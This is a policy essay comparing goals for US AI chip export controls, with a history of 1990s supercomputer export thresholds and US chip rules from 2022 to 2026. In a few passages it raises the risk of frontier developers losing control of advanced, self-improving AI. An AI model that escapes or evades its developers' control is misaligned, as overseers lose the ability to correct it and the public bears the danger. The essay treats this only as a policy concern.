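In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the gap between the time available and the time needed is much larger. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. On that view, no achievable lead is long enough.

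A leader that stops training keeps its chips. It could use them for safety research, keep buying more, and move ahead faster than the rival once it resumed training. This is the best reason to think that a lead in compute gives more room to pause than a lead in models. The argument fails if the rival has meanwhile done something irreversible, such as publishing a dangerous model or starting the kind of self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

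The leader also can't use the same months of its lead for every purpose. If it waits eight months for its safety researchers, the rival may reach the next dangerous capability at the same time as the leader, and defenders will then have no adaptation buffer.

### Would the leader slow down?

The United States is ahead of China, but no American company is eight months ahead of all the others. A company that stopped alone would lose customers within weeks, so the national lead gives it little room to stop unless its competitors stop too. In a dispute over safety limits, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks (Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026)).

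Companies have nonetheless shown some restraint. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its model training. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over possible critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic decided not to release an internal model stronger than its Mythos models, though it was not slowing development broadly (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Most of these decisions delayed public release, but for loss of control it matters how much they delayed what the companies could build.

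In his second essay, from November, Amodei proposes a law requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed one large training run by six weeks. Lifland's group modelled the effects.

| Measure | Estimated delay in fully automating AI research |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months |
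| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks |

It estimated that the six-week delay in training would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued during the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The estimates come from a model with very wide uncertainty, and from people who want a much longer slowdown. But they are the only published figures of their kind, and they suggest that the leader has so far used very little of its lead to slow down.

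In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving the decision to companies at all. Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slower progress, and Karpf doubts that an industry competing for customers and investors can regulate itself. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants the government to be able to block dangerous training runs and releases. The lead argument depends on American law as much as on American chips, because without a rule that binds all the leading companies, they may use a longer lead over China to keep competing with one another.

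### Would the rival speed up?

Critics of chip controls think trying to stay ahead creates the race that makes slowing down impossible. Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could produce "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", according to The Cairo Review. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the later policy to three ideas that became popular in Washington after ChatGPT: human-level AI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. An American official who believes all three will find it very hard to support a pause, and so will a Chinese official who reads them in American speeches.

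The critics' most serious worry is war. If Beijing thought American companies were close to a permanent advantage, it might act first, by attacking data centers or moving against Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips. Bauschard writes that a large American lead could look like "a closing window" from China. Such a response would raise *s* in the formula above, and it could also end the leader's progress and do much wider damage.

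The Cairo Review also argues that the controls block any international agreement on AI safety. Events since then give this claim mixed support. Amodei's September essay called for both slower progress and a ban on selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and Beijing called it a Cold War script (Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Yet in the same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, with chip controls still in place. A hotline is much less than an agreed limit, but it shows that the two governments can cooperate on something while they argue about chips.

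Lifting the controls wouldn't end the race either. China was building its own chip industry years before 2022, and American companies would compete with each other even if China had no AI industry. The critics have a stronger case when they say that an *openly declared* aim of permanent superiority makes a deal harder. Salib (2026) accepts this in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, but argues that because China won't sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get one that slows both countries. Chip controls would then be something to trade away, which a government can't do while also promising to keep China behind for good.

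Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, treats any American slowdown as a concession to China. That follows if the only danger is that China wins, but there is also a danger that American companies build AI they can't control.

### Threats of sabotage

A country might not need to stay ahead of its rival in AI if each could stop the other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that no great power would let another gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. A state that tried would face sabotage, starting with spying and cyberattacks and going as far as the bombing of its data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

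TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that the United States would have good reason to threaten China's data centers if China were about to build an AI that could keep improving itself. By the same argument, Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would have good reason to threaten American data centers if the United States were about to build one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on this threat for only some dangers. Against terrorists, who can't be deterred in the same way, they propose non-proliferation, in which governments track AI chips as they track nuclear material, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards in models. For ordinary rivalry between states, they propose competition, including building more chip factories in the United States so that it depends less on Taiwan. Their plan has a separate means for each danger, which is a considerable advantage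 over plans that rely on one export rule for all of them.

The threat works only if each side can see how advanced the other's AI is. CSIS warned that China would probably hide large clusters, perhaps by drawing on the power supply of aluminium smelters, and that the United States might discover major Chinese advances only a year or two later. That would be too late if the two countries' models are eight months apart. The threat is least reliable against the dangers that are hardest to detect, such as a company greatly speeding up its research with software that runs in its existing data centers. A government that bombs a data center on a mistaken suspicion may also start a war.

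### Limits that include the leader

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Barnett and Scher, argue for a verified limit on everyone. Barnett writes that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so almost any lasting restraint requires countries to check on one another. Amodei starts from the same problem but argues that democracies should stay ahead and slow down within their lead. Barnett concludes that no single country's lead would allow enough restraint.

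Barnett also notes that a government needs almost the same means of monitoring to slow or steer AI as to halt it. A country could therefore build the monitoring system before deciding how strict the limit should be. Announcing a limit far in advance is risky, since states that expect a ban may stockpile chips first.

Lifland proposes something between the two positions. The United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies should resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. In this plan, the lead is a reserve for use during negotiations. Its exact length matters less than in Amodei's plan, but the United States would still have to start with a lead.

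The disagreement is mainly about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks that with the right choices the risks can be very small, and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. If he is right, a year of careful work may be enough, and a universal limit would delay cures for diseases and might let an authoritarian state take the lead by cheating. But a year would achieve little if Lifland is right. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in 2026 that he believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*). His statement is evidence that the leading companies have not solved the problem, but it is little help in estimating whether solving it will take one year or ten.

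### How near is superintelligence?

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman say that the right policy depends on forecasts nobody can yet make with confidence. Sullivan had sought the largest possible lead as national security adviser. In a framework published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, they ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether others can copy breakthroughs easily, and whether China is racing for the frontier (Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). The answers combine into eight possible worlds. In the four where China is racing, their advice on chip controls is roughly as follows.

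| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is achievable | Tighten controls as far as officials can enforce them | Use controls to buy time, and prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread |
| AI levels off | Keep controls, without hindering American sales elsewhere | Expect little benefit, and possibly harm |

If superintelligence is achievable and catching up is easy because China has a good supply of its own chips, they consider chip controls essentially useless. Controls can still slow China down if catching up is easy because of distillation or theft.

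Sullivan and Feldman think the United States could comfortably slow down alone if superintelligence is achievable, catching up is hard and China is not racing. These conditions are a useful test of the lead argument. Chinese developers were close to the frontier in 2026, partly thanks to distillation. Catching up is not easy in every respect, because chips are much harder to copy than models. But 2026 looks more like the world where Sullivan and Feldman recommend preparing for capabilities to spread than the one where they recommend unilateral restraint.

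Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) used the same framework in February to defend selling H200s to China. It argued that progress from larger training runs had apparently stalled, so a short delay would no longer bring a permanent American advantage, while strict controls would shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market. That premise no longer holds. Among other developments, an unreleased version of Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open for more than 150 years, and AI has begun to speed up AI research. The essay's own reasoning now favours tighter controls. Its other argument, that Chinese developers have built capable models on Chinese chips, doesn't depend on how near superintelligence is, although Huawei's small output weakens it.

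Both essays mostly treat superintelligence as a prize. If developers can't control it, winning would be no protection, and its approach is a reason to restrain the leader as well as the rival. Sullivan and Feldman allow for this, suggesting that a later version of their framework might distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. By December 2026, AI that improves itself was central to the debate over American technology controls, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. The prospect of such AI strengthens both the case for keeping a rival behind and the case for stopping everyone, so it can't determine which goal a government should choose.

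One chip policy can serve both goals for a time. Limiting China's supply of chips leaves fewer developers close to a dangerous capability, and a government can use export controls to press countries that refuse a common limit. The goals conflict when the leader reaches that limit itself, because it must then stop extending the lead it has been protecting.

| Danger | Fitting goal | Actors covered | What defeats it |
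|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by small groups | Fixed-capability, until defences are in place | Every developer able to train and release a dangerous model | A single release or theft of the weights; methods cheap enough for small developers |
| Rivalry, where the better AI wins | Frontier-relative, for as long as the rivalry lasts | The rival state and its companies, including chips they rent abroad | Distillation and theft; a lapse in the controls; the rival's own chip industry |
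| Rivalry, where an adequate model is enough | Fixed-capability, though chip controls can only delay it | The rival state | Chips it already has; better methods |
| Loss of control | Fixed-capability, until developers can control stronger models | Every frontier developer, including the leader | A leader that won't stop; a rival that carries on in secret; better methods |

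## What supercomputer export controls showed

The United States limited exports of fast computers long before AI chips existed, and officials wanted those limits to serve both goals. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, describes a policy of keeping a military advantage over potential adversaries and stopping the spread of technologies used to develop weapons of mass destruction, without giving up too many exports. Keeping a military advantage is a frontier-relative goal, while preventing a country from designing a nuclear weapon is a fixed-capability goal.

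### CoCom and the Soviet lag

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to stop Western goods and technology from strengthening the militaries of the Soviet bloc. The bloc had larger armies, so Western governments relied on better equipment and wanted to keep their technological lead. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer sale to a communist country needed US government approval. How easily sellers got it depended on politics. The Ford administration let Control Data sell large computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, while the Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled sales over human rights and the invasion of Afghanistan.

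*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study funded by the Commerce Department, called the computer controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations". According to the study, there were few known cases of a hostile state secretly obtaining and using a powerful Western computer. The fastest Soviet computer to go into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, could do 94 million calculations a second. The American Cray-1, on sale since 1976, had a peak of 160 million. The Soviet Union was thus about a decade behind, but its chipmaking was weak for other reasons too, and nobody knows how much of the lag CoCom caused.

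Personal computers made the old approach impossible because factories in many countries were making them by the million. In January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped trying to control models such as the IBM PC-XT. It concentrated on supercomputers, which only American and Japanese companies were making in any number. Under a 1984 agreement, the two governments jointly controlled exports of the ten or so fastest machines. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is a voluntary forum.

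### When a threshold makes sense

Without the Soviet Union, officials worried less about one superpower and more about particular weapons programmes in several countries. They needed to know which computers those programmes depended on. Goodman and colleagues argued that a control on computers makes sense only under three conditions:

- Some important military application needs a powerful computer.
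- A country of concern has the scientists and armed forces to make use of it.
- Governments can actually control computers that powerful.

To test the third condition, Goodman and colleagues estimated a lower limit of controllability. This is the speed of the fastest computer that a country of concern can get regardless of the rules, either by building it or by buying a Western model that officials can't track. A computer is hard to track if it is small and cheap, if dealers sell thousands of them, or if the owner can upgrade it without help. In 1994, for example, Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor machine for $128,000 that buyers could later expand to 18 processors. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such a model became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, once there was a second-hand market.

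They measured speed in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit used in the export rules at the time. They estimated that the lower limit was between 4,000 and 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

To test the first condition, they asked engineers for the slowest computer that could still do each job usefully. It was sometimes far slower than the one the engineers had used. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a 189-Mtops mainframe, but its senior scientists thought a 0.8-Mtops machine would have been just enough. The minimum speed for a given problem also falls over time, because better algorithms and software get the same result with fewer calculations.

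If *L* is the lower limit of controllability and *R* is the smallest requirement above it among the applications that matter, a sensible threshold *T* satisfies

*L* ≤ *T* < *R*.

If officials set *T* below *L*, they burden sellers without stopping anyone. If they set it at *R* or above, they allow the export of a computer that somebody needs for a weapon. *L* rises every year and *R* slowly falls, so the control on any one application eventually stops working.

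| Application | Minimum computer in 1995 | Could controls still deny it? |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation nuclear weapon | A personal computer, or none | No |
| Later-generation nuclear weapon | At least 1,500 Mtops, plus data from nuclear tests | Not by controlling computers |
| Breaking codes by trying every key | A network of ordinary workstations | No |
| Developing submarine-hunting sonar | About 7,000 Mtops or more | Yes, for a year or two |
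| Detailed military weather forecasts | More than 10,000 Mtops | Yes, for a few years |

Goodman and colleagues concluded that there was still room for a control threshold in 1995, but that most of the roughly 600 research and testing applications they plotted could no longer be controlled. Those included basic nuclear weapon design and codebreaking, which officials had cited for decades to justify the rules. American scientists had designed the first atomic bombs with mechanical calculators. A country that wanted more advanced bombs had too little test data, and no computer then on sale could make up for that.

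Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Fast computers had many military uses, but few of these were at once extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country, and impossible to run on a computer that anyone could buy.

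### A threshold that followed the market

The Clinton administration used the 1995 study to rewrite the rules. From January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. China, Russia, India and Israel were among the 50 in the third tier, where civilian buyers could get up to 7,000 Mtops without a licence and military buyers up to 2,000. US presidents raised the thresholds seven times in the nine years to January 2002. The main steps are listed below, with figures for the third tier from 1996 on.

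| Date | Threshold in Mtops |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 decision rested on weak evidence. The Stanford researchers had given no data showing that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were uncontrollable, and had not estimated what controlling them would cost. Nobody had assessed what China or Russia could do with faster machines, and the study's lead author said the government didn't collect the necessary information. Officials also couldn't explain why they had chosen 2,000 Mtops for military buyers when their own study put the lower limit at more than twice that.

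The 1996 rules left exporters to decide whether a foreign buyer was civilian or military. The number of licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

The claim that the machines were uncontrollable remained in dispute. In May 1998 the Commerce Department announced that an earlier forecast had proved correct and that computers above 2,000 Mtops were now widely available. Four months later, GAO found that third-tier countries could not readily buy them from foreign makers without restrictions. Both could be true because American companies dominated the market, so computers that were common worldwide might still come mostly from companies that had to obey US rules.

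A law Congress had already passed in November 1997 required the president to justify each new increase. The president had to report whether other countries could supply such computers, list all their potential military uses, and assess how those uses would affect national security. GAO repeatedly found the reports inadequate. The August 2000 report covered 22 military applications, although the 1998 Stanford study had identified 172 that ran on computers up to the new threshold. In its testimony that year, *Export Controls*, GAO complained that the government had yet to explain which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance.

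By August 2000, officials were basing the thresholds on expected market supply. They set the limit at 28,000 Mtops that month because they expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 Mtops to be widely available within months. Eighteen months later they chose 190,000 because the computer industry had told them that servers of about that speed would soon be sold in large numbers. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO checked with the ten companies named in the president's report and found only one that was making such a server. Defense officials told GAO that the market and their view of what they could control, rather than the computers' military uses, had determined the figure.

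A threshold that rises with the market can serve the goal of keeping a rival behind, because the rival gets ordinary computers while the leader keeps the best ones. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and favoured indexing them. But designing a weapon doesn't require more calculation just because computers have improved, so every increase in the threshold put more weapons work within a buyer's reach. In 2001 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency concluded that computers with an effective speed of 10,000 Mtops or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapon designers. A few months later, Chinese buyers could get machines with a theoretical speed 19 times as high without a licence.

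Even the remaining lead was narrow. Computers of 190,000 Mtops or less met 98 percent of the US Defense Department's military computing needs. The other 2 percent may have included some of the most important work, and American engineers still had better software and more experience. But if officials mainly wanted to keep China's armed forces behind, agreeing to sell China nearly all the computing speed that US forces used worked against that goal.

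### Ordinary processors, linked together

The export rules applied to single machines, but a buyer could connect many permitted machines into a cluster and split a large problem among them. GAO reported that by early 2000, clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 Mtops, two and a half times the threshold that officials set that August. GAO called the whole system ineffective for this reason. A computing centre in India that the Commerce Department had blacklisted as a proliferation risk was advertising its own cluster design.

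Desktop computers then caught up with the old limits. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, most new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, so many office computers would have needed a licence for export to China in 1996. Sixteen of the fastest had a combined theoretical speed above the 190,000 Mtops threshold.

How much a cluster helped depended on the problem. In codebreaking, each computer can try its own share of the keys without waiting for the others. In a weather forecast, every patch of air affects its neighbours, so the computers have to exchange data constantly. Goodman and colleagues cite a test in which up to 16 linked workstations ran a weather model at a quarter of the speed of a single Cray processor. The workstations had more theoretical speed in total, but the network between them was too slow. Clusters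 were also too bulky and used too much power for a radar aircraft or a drone.

This explains a disagreement that GAO recorded in 2002. The State Department said that clusters had made it impossible to control high-performance computers effectively, while a Defense Department analysis had found that a cluster could not match a single machine. Staff at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to operate. A threshold could therefore still hinder some users, but officials hadn't done the analysis needed to identify them. In 2006 the government replaced Mtops with a new unit, weighted teraflops. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the justification still did not meet the law's requirements.

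### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

The 1990s controls failed mainly because the computer industry was making faster processors for offices and homes, and countries of concern could buy them. Advanced AI chips come from far fewer factories. A government that controls those factories' output, and the machines and memory they need, can limit a rival's supply for years, as the Soviet case suggests. The spread of personal computers is therefore weak evidence that chip controls can't keep a rival behind.

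AI chips are not easy to track, though. By the tests that Goodman and colleagues used, a single AI chip resembles the workstations they considered uncontrollable, because it is small, it passes through middlemen, and millions are in use. Computer companies told them that keeping track of machines became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. Smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of chips to China, which is consistent with that estimate. But a cluster of 100,000 chips is more like an old Cray, since it needs a special building, a large power supply and expert staff.

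Controls on AI chips fail to keep a fixed capability out of reach, as supercomputer controls did in the 1990s, but for a different reason. In the 1990s, it was mainly faster hardware that put the calculations for a weapon within a buyer's reach. Officials tried to keep the control threshold just above what anyone could buy, and it rose about 1.8-fold a year between February 1994 and January 2002. At that rate, a tenfold margin lasts nearly four years. Export controls can slow the growth of a rival's AI hardware, but better methods alone use up the same margin in about two years if they improve threefold a year, or in one year if they improve tenfold.

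Goodman and colleagues saw the beginnings of this problem. They thought the common claim that scientists with poor computers invent better algorithms to compensate might be true in some cases. They recommended reviewing the thresholds at least once a year. That would be too slow for a cap meant to keep an AI capability out of reach, because the cap could be three to ten times too loose by the first review.

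Denying someone a supercomputer also worked for longer than denying them a training cluster does. A navy needed a supercomputer every day to produce detailed weather forecasts, but a huge cluster is necessary for a dangerous AI model only until somebody has trained it.

Clusters of linked computers got around limits on single machines, and Huawei's 384-chip system now gets around the weakness of its single chips in the same way. The nuclear case shows that officials should also check, before choosing any threshold, whether computing power is what holds the other side back. A group trying to make a biological weapon may instead lack laboratory skill or materials, in which case a shortage of chips would delay it no more than a shortage of supercomputers delayed the first atomic bombs.

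## What US governments have said the chip controls are for

Like the officials who raised the limits on supercomputer exports, officials writing rules for AI chips since 2022 have listed dangerous uses, from nuclear weapon design to mass surveillance. But they have usually described their goal as a lead over China.

To set a fixed-capability goal, officials would have to name a dangerous use and say how much of the capability is too much, so that people could tell later whether the policy had failed. Keeping China from getting a model that can shut down a power grid without human help would be such a goal. Keeping China from improving its missiles would be too vague, because China already has missiles and nobody has said what level of improvement would be unacceptable.

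### From a couple of generations to the largest possible lead

Before 2022, the United States refused to export chips and other technologies to China on two main grounds, according to *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Either the items were likely to serve a military purpose, or the sale would weaken America's advantage in advanced commercial technologies that might also have military applications. The second ground already aimed to keep China behind, though the aim was modest. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the old approach a "sliding scale", under which the United States had to stay "only a couple of generations ahead".

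Sullivan abandoned that approach in a speech on 16 September 2022, saying of advanced logic and memory chips that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). His reason was that these chips are "foundational", meaning that progress in many other fields depends on them. He named no weapon or AI capability that China must never have. Kevin Wolf, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

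The government had started restricting AI chips before Sullivan spoke. Around the beginning of that month, Nvidia told investors that it now needed licences to sell its best AI chips to China and Russia, and that officials had cited the risk of military use. Within about two weeks, Sullivan was justifying the same policy as a way to keep the US ahead.

Sullivan also described a third purpose, which is to make a rival weaker in absolute terms, whether or not anyone else is ahead. He said sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, which showed that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and gradually weaken their armed forces. Sullivan was talking about a country at war and didn't propose the same treatment for China, but he called such controls a new strategic asset for the United States and its allies.

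### The uses named in October 2022

Three weeks after the speech, BIS published the first broad controls on AI chips for China. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials said China was using advanced computing to:

- make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate
- run autonomous military systems, such as those for radar and jamming
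- improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles
- monitor and track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

Officials set no level for any of these, although most sound like fixed capabilities. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and BIS noted in the same rule that it was rapidly developing exascale supercomputers. An exascale machine does 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly 100 million times the speed that the Energy Department's nuclear security agency had considered useful to Chinese weapon designers in 2001. The new controls could limit improvements to China's weapons, but they could not keep China from designing nuclear weapons on a computer.

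BIS also mentioned China's announced intention to become the world leader in AI by 2030. This goal matters only to a government that cares who is ahead, since it is not itself a weapon or an abuse.

Officials would apply a presumption of denial to most buyers in China, refusing a licence unless the applicant could show a good reason to grant it. The rule also covered buyers other than the army and its suppliers. In a separate part about Americans who help Chinese chip factories, officials explained that a narrower control would fail because a supplier often can't tell what its product will be used for, since China's policy of military-civil fusion removes barriers between civilian companies and the defence industry.

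### The updates of 2023 and 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave both goals when it tightened the controls in October 2023. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it wrote that controlling these chips was critical for "preventing or limiting" the further development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance technology. Two sentences later it warned that China wanted AI to help it reach its goal of "surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies". This second concern is about keeping a rival behind. The two goals could lead to different decisions about a chip that is good enough for surveillance but too weak to help China overtake anyone.

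They also cited American technology leadership as a reason for restraint. BIS said it had tried not to undercut that leadership or interfere too much with trade. One member of Congress had passed on a company's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American products that the 2022 rule excluded. BIS replied that it shared the concern about rules that bind only American companies.

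Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, made a much more sweeping statement that December. She warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to get round a limit and it enabled China "to do AI", she would control it the next day. Taken literally, that would deny China AI altogether. The rules never went that far, and Raimondo was probably trying to deter companies such as Nvidia, which had designed weaker chips for the Chinese market after the 2022 rule.

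Sullivan was more careful in October 2024. According to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024), he said companies should not sell advanced technology to countries that could use it to gain a military advantage over the United States. But he also said it would be a mistake to return to the Cold War, when rivals hardly traded. On this account, the United States sought the largest possible lead in a few technologies, not across the whole economy.

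Officials came closer to naming a fixed capability in December 2024, when they restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that advanced AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop WMD". It also named powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

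The danger that AI could help amateurs is a reason to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach. But the rule was meant to hold back the Chinese government, which has plenty of experts. Restricting China's memory supply could delay amateurs only by delaying the models that Chinese companies publish.

Most of BIS's explanation was about China's effort to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry, which China wanted to help it build a world-class military by 2049. US officials wanted to stop that effort. A Chinese chip industry could help China develop many capabilities, so hindering it could serve either goal.

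### The Diffusion Rule and malicious actors

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced models. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI away from malicious actors. Countries and companies that accepted security measures would still get the best American models and the large clusters of chips needed to train them.

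This was the closest the government had come to a fixed-capability goal in a chip rule. Earlier rules had mainly concerned China, but a malicious actor could be anyone in any country. Controlling the weights also served this purpose, but the control covered only "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. A malicious actor could still download an open-weight model with the same abilities.

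When the White House announced the rule, it also warned that hostile countries sought to undermine American leadership in AI, and it called for a world in which AI "runs on American rails". The rule was therefore supposed to prevent misuse, protect the American lead and win customers.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. Companies would have had to start complying with most of the rule two days later. Industry and allied governments had objected to its effects. On the same day as the announcement, BIS warned that anyone using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked breaking American export law. Such a warning can discourage foreign companies from buying Chinese chips, which slows Huawei and helps American sellers.

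### The fourth-best chip

The second Trump administration began by tightening the controls on China. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of the chip ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the administration let the sales resume.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the reversal on CNBC. He said the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip, the H20. He wanted to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software written for them. Lutnick also linked the sales to a deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets.

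Lutnick's ranking describes a goal set relative to the frontier. The other two aims are commercial and diplomatic. If Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, switching to Huawei's becomes expensive, and Nvidia keeps the revenue and the customers. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, similarly argued that a ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market.

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* reported in October 2022 that opponents of Biden's controls were already making much the same argument. By mid-2025, senior officials were using this criticism of Biden's policy to justify their own.

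Yet the administration still supported denying China computing power. Its AI Action Plan, published about a week after Lutnick spoke, called keeping advanced AI compute from adversaries "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". The plan also urged American companies to sell complete packages of chips, models and software to allies.

These commercial aims can help the United States stay ahead, because sales abroad pay for research on the next generation of chips. They do little to keep a dangerous capability out of reach, because a Chinese laboratory that depends on Nvidia can still use the chips it has bought to train a dangerous model.

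In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The payment serves a fiscal aim and gives the government an interest in more sales, but it doesn't make the chips less useful to the Chinese army.

The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. BIS cited America's "technological superiority" and the security benefits of its leadership in AI. Officials did not name any weapon or dangerous AI capability when explaining the change.

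The stated purpose of the conditions on sales was to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Read literally, this allows China to draw level, and China could have multiplied its total compute several times before reaching that limit. The goal is weaker than Sullivan's, which was the largest possible lead, or Lutnick's, which was to keep China a few chips behind.

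Officials may have intended something stricter, since the conditions themselves do more than prevent China from overtaking. The seller has to certify that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders
- exports will not use factory capacity needed for equal or better chips for American users
- China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers have
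- the buyer will screen out unauthorised users, including those who connect over the internet.

An independent American laboratory also has to test the chips before they leave the country. The first three conditions protect American supply, and therefore the American lead. Only the screening of users has much to do with how the chips are used, and BIS would have had to know a lot about the buyers to enforce it.

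### Training advanced "super intelligence"

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an American chip could often rent one abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that giving a foreigner access to a computer over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data center that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes.

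According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule is meant to undermine the ability of the companies it targets to use American chips "to train advanced SI models", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence".

Keeping superintelligence, in the usual sense of the word, from a rival would be a fixed-capability goal. But on 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The rule also calls ordinary AI chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors, and it almost certainly uses the term to mean advanced AI models in general. Agencies were still using both the old and new terms in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so official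 documents from this period will be easy to misread.

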